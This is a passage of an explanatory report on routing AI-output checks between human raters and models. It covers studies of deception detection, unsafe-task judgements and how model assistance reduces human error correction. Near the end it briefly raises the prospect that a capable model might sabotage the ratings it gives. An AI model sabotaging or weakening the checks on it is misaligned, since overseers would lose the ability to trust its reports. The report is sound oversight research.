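Preferential Mixture-of-Experts sends as many cases to a human-written guideline as its loss margin allows. In the kidney system, a program learns the readable rules, and a person receives only the cases those rules leave undecided. The gate routes cases by how certain the rules are, without estimating whether a person would do better. People receive 6.5% of cases because of the amount of data and where the threshold is set, and this share would shrink as records accumulated.

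The two designs also treat the official list differently. The list is itself a set of human rules, and a designer who preferred it could keep a kidney in sequence whenever the models abstain. A kidney would then leave the sequence only if its whole interval lay below the threshold, and a higher β would make departures even rarer. Pollack and colleagues did not test this version, so its effect on discards is unknown.

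Li and colleagues preferred human expertise when choosing variables. Transplant experts rejected three of the ten variables in a random forest, including donor height and smoking history, and proposed six substitutes. The researchers tested all 20 combinations of three substitutes and kept the best. The AUC was 0.905, compared with 0.904 before, so the substitution did not reduce accuracy. When biopsy results were included, a similar substitution changed the AUC from 0.906 to 0.905.

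## Human raters and AI models checking AI outputs

No study has compared the kidney system's reviewers with a model, but researchers have compared people with models at another task, checking the output of AI systems. Developers need to know whether a system's answers are true and its actions safe, and either a person or another model can check this. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on 3,957 items from eight datasets.

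The tasks included checking facts, solving reasoning puzzles, choosing the reply a user would prefer, and judging whether an AI system was being deceptive or unsafe. The 416 raters were lay people from an online pool of workers. They gave 35,613 judgements, three for each item in each of three conditions. In one condition they had no help, and in the other two they had different kinds of help from a model. The most common of the three answers counted as the committee's answer. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each model's answer was the most common of five attempts.

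Without help, the committees were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The gap was much larger on some tasks. On the items kept for testing, people scored 84.7% and Sonnet 78.3% at deciding which tasks a household robot should refuse, while on 58 questions about bias, people scored 37.9% and Sonnet 84.5%.

The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model was less than 70% accurate. They rejected datasets most often because models had nearly mastered them. The results therefore describe tasks that are hard for models, and people would probably add less on easier ones.

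### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of items on which the human answer is right and the model's is wrong. The risk is the share on which the model is right and the human answer is wrong. For unassisted committees and Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%. Out of 1,000 typical items, the counts would be:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
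|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 498 | 127 |
| Committee wrong | 155 | 220 |

A perfect gate would choose a right answer whenever Sonnet or the committees had one, so it would get 498 + 127 + 155 = 780 items right, or 78.0%. Its lead over Sonnet is the share of items that only the committees got right (the opportunity), and its lead over the committees is the share that only Sonnet got right (the risk). Its lead over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of these shares, 12.7 points.

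This gain depends on how often the committees and Sonnet fail on the same items, as well as on their accuracies. If their errors were unrelated, the committees would have correctly judged 62.5% of the 347 items that Sonnet got wrong, or about 217, and a perfect gate would reach 87%. The committees correctly judged only 127 of them because many items were hard for both. If two judges always failed on the same items, no gate could gain anything by choosing between them.

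People still complemented Sonnet better than a second model did. Gemini and the human committees were about equally accurate, but on the test items, a perfect gate between Sonnet and Gemini would reach 74.9% accuracy, while one between Sonnet and the committees would reach 79.1%.

These limits apply to a gate that picks one of two answers. A system that combines answers can sometimes be right when both are wrong. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) trains models that take a person's label as an extra input, and matches each new user to a group of people who make similar mistakes. It measures how many of a user's wrong labels the model corrects and how many right ones it makes wrong. It reports that the models were more accurate than individual annotators on several image and text datasets.

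### What real gates achieved

Whenever a real gate chooses the human, it may correct an error or introduce one. Its accuracy is

model's accuracy + (items where it chooses the human and only the human is right) − (items where it chooses the human and only the model is right)

with all three terms as shares of the total. Suppose a gate chooses the human for 60% of the items that only the human gets right and 40% of those that only the model gets right. Its accuracy changes by 0.6 × 12.7 − 0.4 × 15.5 = +1.4 points. If it chose the human for half of each kind, accuracy would fall by 1.4 points. To break even, it must choose the human about 1.2 times as often on the first kind as on the second.

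Shi and colleagues tested gates that used several measures of confidence, including the model's own estimate and the agreement among its five answers. Some gates chose the human or the model, whichever was more confident. Others chose the human when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and others used regressions to predict whether each was right.

The researchers tried 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of rescaling it, and a pairing of people with a model. For each, they reported the gate that did best on the test data, which should make the results look better than they would in use. Even so, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people or the model alone.

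Pooling the 3,163 test items gives a slightly better result. Sonnet alone was right about 67.0% of them, and the best gate between Sonnet and unassisted committees was right about 68.0%, a gain of one of the 12 percentage points available. With Gemini, the regression gate always chose the model, so it missed all 418 items that only the committees got right. The threshold gate sent only 54 items to people.

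### Why confidence is a poor guide

A gate needs confidence scores that are calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The second property is called discrimination. A model that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a gate can't use that number to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The AUC, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement within the human committees. Rescaling the confidence can improve its calibration without improving the AUC.

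A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on individual tasks. Fitting one correction to all the datasets together reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 4 and 9 points, but the gap within individual datasets remained 14 to 18 points. A model may be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another, and these errors partly cancel when the results are pooled.

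Even a useful signal may produce only a small gain. Suppose a gate flags 300 of 1,000 items for people, and Sonnet gets about half of them wrong, compared with 35% of all items. If people do as well on the flagged items as on other items of the same kind, they correct about 55 of the 150 wrong answers but make about 36 of the 150 right ones wrong, so overall accuracy rises by only 1.9 percentage points.

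People also don't always do better when a model is uncertain. On items where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people won 33 disagreements and lost 17 on questions about culture, but won 11 and lost 17 on reasoning puzzles.

Other errors came with high confidence. On unsafe household tasks, the human raters and the model were sometimes each unanimous but disagreed with each other, and the gate broke these ties in favour of the model. With Sonnet, it missed 39 human corrections this way. A designer who prefers human judgement would give ties to the raters. This would have recovered those corrections, but it would also have replaced the model's correct answers wherever the raters were unanimous and wrong, so the net effect is unclear.

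Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a gate must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where the human or the model is better, which can be impossible when people have private information. They also point out that if a gate needed a full description of how both behave, it could make the predictions itself and the team would be unnecessary.

### Signals from inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal errors that its stated confidence does not. Most developers of leading models don't give outsiders access to this activity, so Shi and colleagues used Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model whose internals they could read. They trained probes, small classifiers that use the internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. They also fine-tuned versions of the model to estimate its confidence. Some of these methods gave small gains on particular datasets, but none consistently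 improved on the better single source.

Another probe learned directly from past cases to choose between people and Qwen before Qwen answered. It sent 95.8% of the items to people. On more than 3,000 items, it got only 13 more correct answers than always choosing people.

An experiment on an earlier set of items suggests that better signals are possible. The correctness of four of Qwen's attempts at an item predicted whether a fifth would be right with an AUC of 0.86, but a real gate can't use this signal because it requires the correct answers. The fine-tuned estimator had an AUC of 0.73, and agreement among five attempts had an AUC of 0.70. A version of the estimator trained to predict whether a person would be right reached only 0.61, and poor estimates of human accuracy limit a gate even when the model's confidence is informative.

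The researchers also tried a gate that used written rules. GPT-5.4-mini read each question and followed plain-English instructions for choosing between people and the AI model. For example, the instructions assigned people questions about named individuals that they could look up online, and assigned the AI model searches through long documents. The rules came from patterns found in an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026).

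Averaged over the eight datasets, this gate was 1.1 points less accurate than GPT-5.4-mini answering alone, a difference within the margin of error. It was 15 points less accurate than a perfect gate. On one deception dataset, it was 4.6 points more accurate than the model but 7 points less accurate than people.

Anyone can read these rules, but the gate applied them inconsistently. When the researchers added examples to the instructions, the gate changed its choice for 20 of 54 logic puzzles. Its recorded explanations described the same puzzles as careful execution of a procedure when it chose people and as formal reasoning when it chose the model.

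### How assistance reduced human corrections

Designers can show people the model's work and let them decide, instead of choosing between two separate answers themselves. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then either divided the open questions further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

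The next table shows the committees' results. The opportunity and perfect-gate figures for assisted committees follow from their accuracy on the items the model got wrong.

| Committee and model | Committee accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Opportunity | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 12.7% | 78.0% |
| Suggested answers, with Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 7.1% | 72.4% |
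| Unassisted, with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 13.2% | 76.6% |
| Smaller questions, with Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 8.0% | 71.4% |

With help, people did better where the model was right, by 7.3 points with suggested answers and 11.5 points with smaller questions. But they corrected far fewer of the model's errors, so their overall accuracy changed little. A study that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the drop in corrections.

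Raters often missed the right answer when it was among the suggestions. When Sonnet's preferred suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on a deception dataset and 16% on a dataset of user preferences. They didn't know which suggestion Sonnet preferred. With smaller questions, people often had little left to do. On the culture dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the answers.

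The researchers describe these comparisons as observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. Some of the differences between conditions may therefore come from having different raters.

The researchers also found two errors in their data that distorted the comparison. Leftover answers from an earlier collection had given some unassisted committees about seven members instead of three, which raised those committees' accuracy. On the culture dataset, a program had discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers from raters who were given smaller questions. The published results correct both errors.

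The reference answers are also imperfect. On the preference dataset, a judgment counts as right if it agrees with the person who took part in the original conversation, but the raters didn't see the earlier turns of that conversation.

### Fact-checking, where people added accuracy

Routing worked better in an earlier study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People and a model judged whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The model, which could search the web, judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of these judgements that matched the most common one.

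The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human committees on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or less, the committees were right on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%. Sending these sentences to the committees added about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, but other cut-offs below 74% also improved accuracy.

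Routing worked here because the model's confidence tracked its accuracy well, and because people's accuracy fell less than the model's on the sentences that were hard for the model.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences. Only showing search results and quoted evidence, without the model's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. Where the model was right, raters were 79.3% accurate with this help and 71.3% accurate without it. Where the model was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate with it and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the display also included the model's reasoning and verdict, raters became less accurate where the model was wrong.

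Routing reached 91.3% with committees that saw only the evidence. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and routing with unassisted committees reached 90.3%. By then, showing evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made raters worse. Practice, like fatigue and messages about deferral, can change how people perform, so a gate trained on their past answers can mispredict their later performance.

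### Wider tasks and earlier experiments

Xu and colleagues extended the approach to questions on specialist knowledge, long documents and deception, using 1,886 items from nine sources. On the 952 test items, lay committees were right on 49.9% and the model, GPT-5-mini, on 68.9%. Only the committees were right on 8.9% of items (the opportunity), which implies that only the model was right on about 28% (the risk). To break even, a gate therefore had to be about three times as likely to choose people on items where only they were right as on items where only the model was right.

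| Study | Committee | Model | Best gate, unassisted people | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% | 79.1% |

The 0.4-point gain in Xu and colleagues' study amounts to about four items, and they estimate the study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence identified its errors no better than chance. Specialists might have added more, since some questions required graduate-level science.

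One version of splitting tasks into smaller questions failed on deception. The model asked about the subject of a conversation, such as gardening, instead of whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously, and all 17 resulting test answers were wrong. Shi and colleagues later changed the method so that each smaller question had to serve the overall aim.

Routing also produced a clear gain on one set of factual questions in the study by Shi and colleagues. Sonnet was correct on 81.2% of them and the committees on 80.4%, while the best gate between them reached 86.2%. But Gemini alone was correct on 89.2%, so a developer would have gained more by switching to Gemini than by adding people.

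Earlier experiments mostly gave people a model's advice and let them make the final decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

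The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination improved on both, with g = 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, working with people made the result worse than the AI's own, with g = −0.54. In one set of experiments with the same design, the AI was right about 73% of the cases in two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
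|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. They also found losses in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as they usually do when checking AI outputs, and a possible gain in tasks where people created content, such as text or images.

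A reanalysis of the same literature, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggests that explanations may help if people can learn from their mistakes. Explanations were associated with gains when participants found out whether their answers were right, and with losses when they didn't. The reanalysis compares different experiments, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

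### What a preference for people would cost

A perfect gate could send many more items to people without losing accuracy. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and the committees were either both right or both wrong on 71.8% of the items. A perfect gate could therefore use people for anywhere from 12.7% to 84.5% of the items and still have an accuracy of 78.0%.

Without a gate that can distinguish between items, the loss in accuracy depends on the average accuracy gap between the model and the committee. If a developer replaced the model's answer with a committee's on a random 20% of items, accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points based on Shi and colleagues' figures, 1.4 points based on Jain and colleagues' and 3.8 points based on Xu and colleagues'.

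This loss of accuracy grows as models improve. Suppose a model reaches 90% accuracy on the items that Shi and colleagues used, while the committees stay at 62.5% and still correctly answer 36.7% of the items the model gets wrong. The share of items that only the committees get right (the opportunity) would shrink to 3.7%, and the share that only the model gets right (the risk) would grow to 31.2%. Sending a random 20% of items to people would then lower accuracy by 5.5 points. To break even, a gate would have to choose people more than eight times as often on items only they get right as on items only the model gets right. If the model's remaining errors were also harder for people, the opportunity would be smaller still.

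When a model helps people, a high human share can seem to involve little loss of accuracy. Committees with smaller questions were slightly more accurate than Gemini, so a developer could send them every item, for a human share of 100%, without losing accuracy. But much of their judgement would repeat the model's, and they would correct only about a fifth of Gemini's errors, compared with more than a third without help.

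There are reasons to involve people even where they are less accurate than models. Jain and colleagues argue that people need to say what they want in new situations, and that a capable model might sabotage the ratings it gives. A test for human information, such as the one for physicians' decisions, could show whether people's judgements still add something to a stronger model's, but not how much they protect against sabotage.

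Overall accuracy also counts every error equally. In one group of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused two that people accepted. On safe tasks, people refused 15 that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused one that people accepted. If carrying out an unsafe task is worse than refusing a safe one, people's advantage is larger than the difference in accuracy suggests. Help from a model reduced this advantage. On detailed unsafe plans, people were 89.7% accurate without help, 84.9% with smaller questions and 81.2% with suggested answers.
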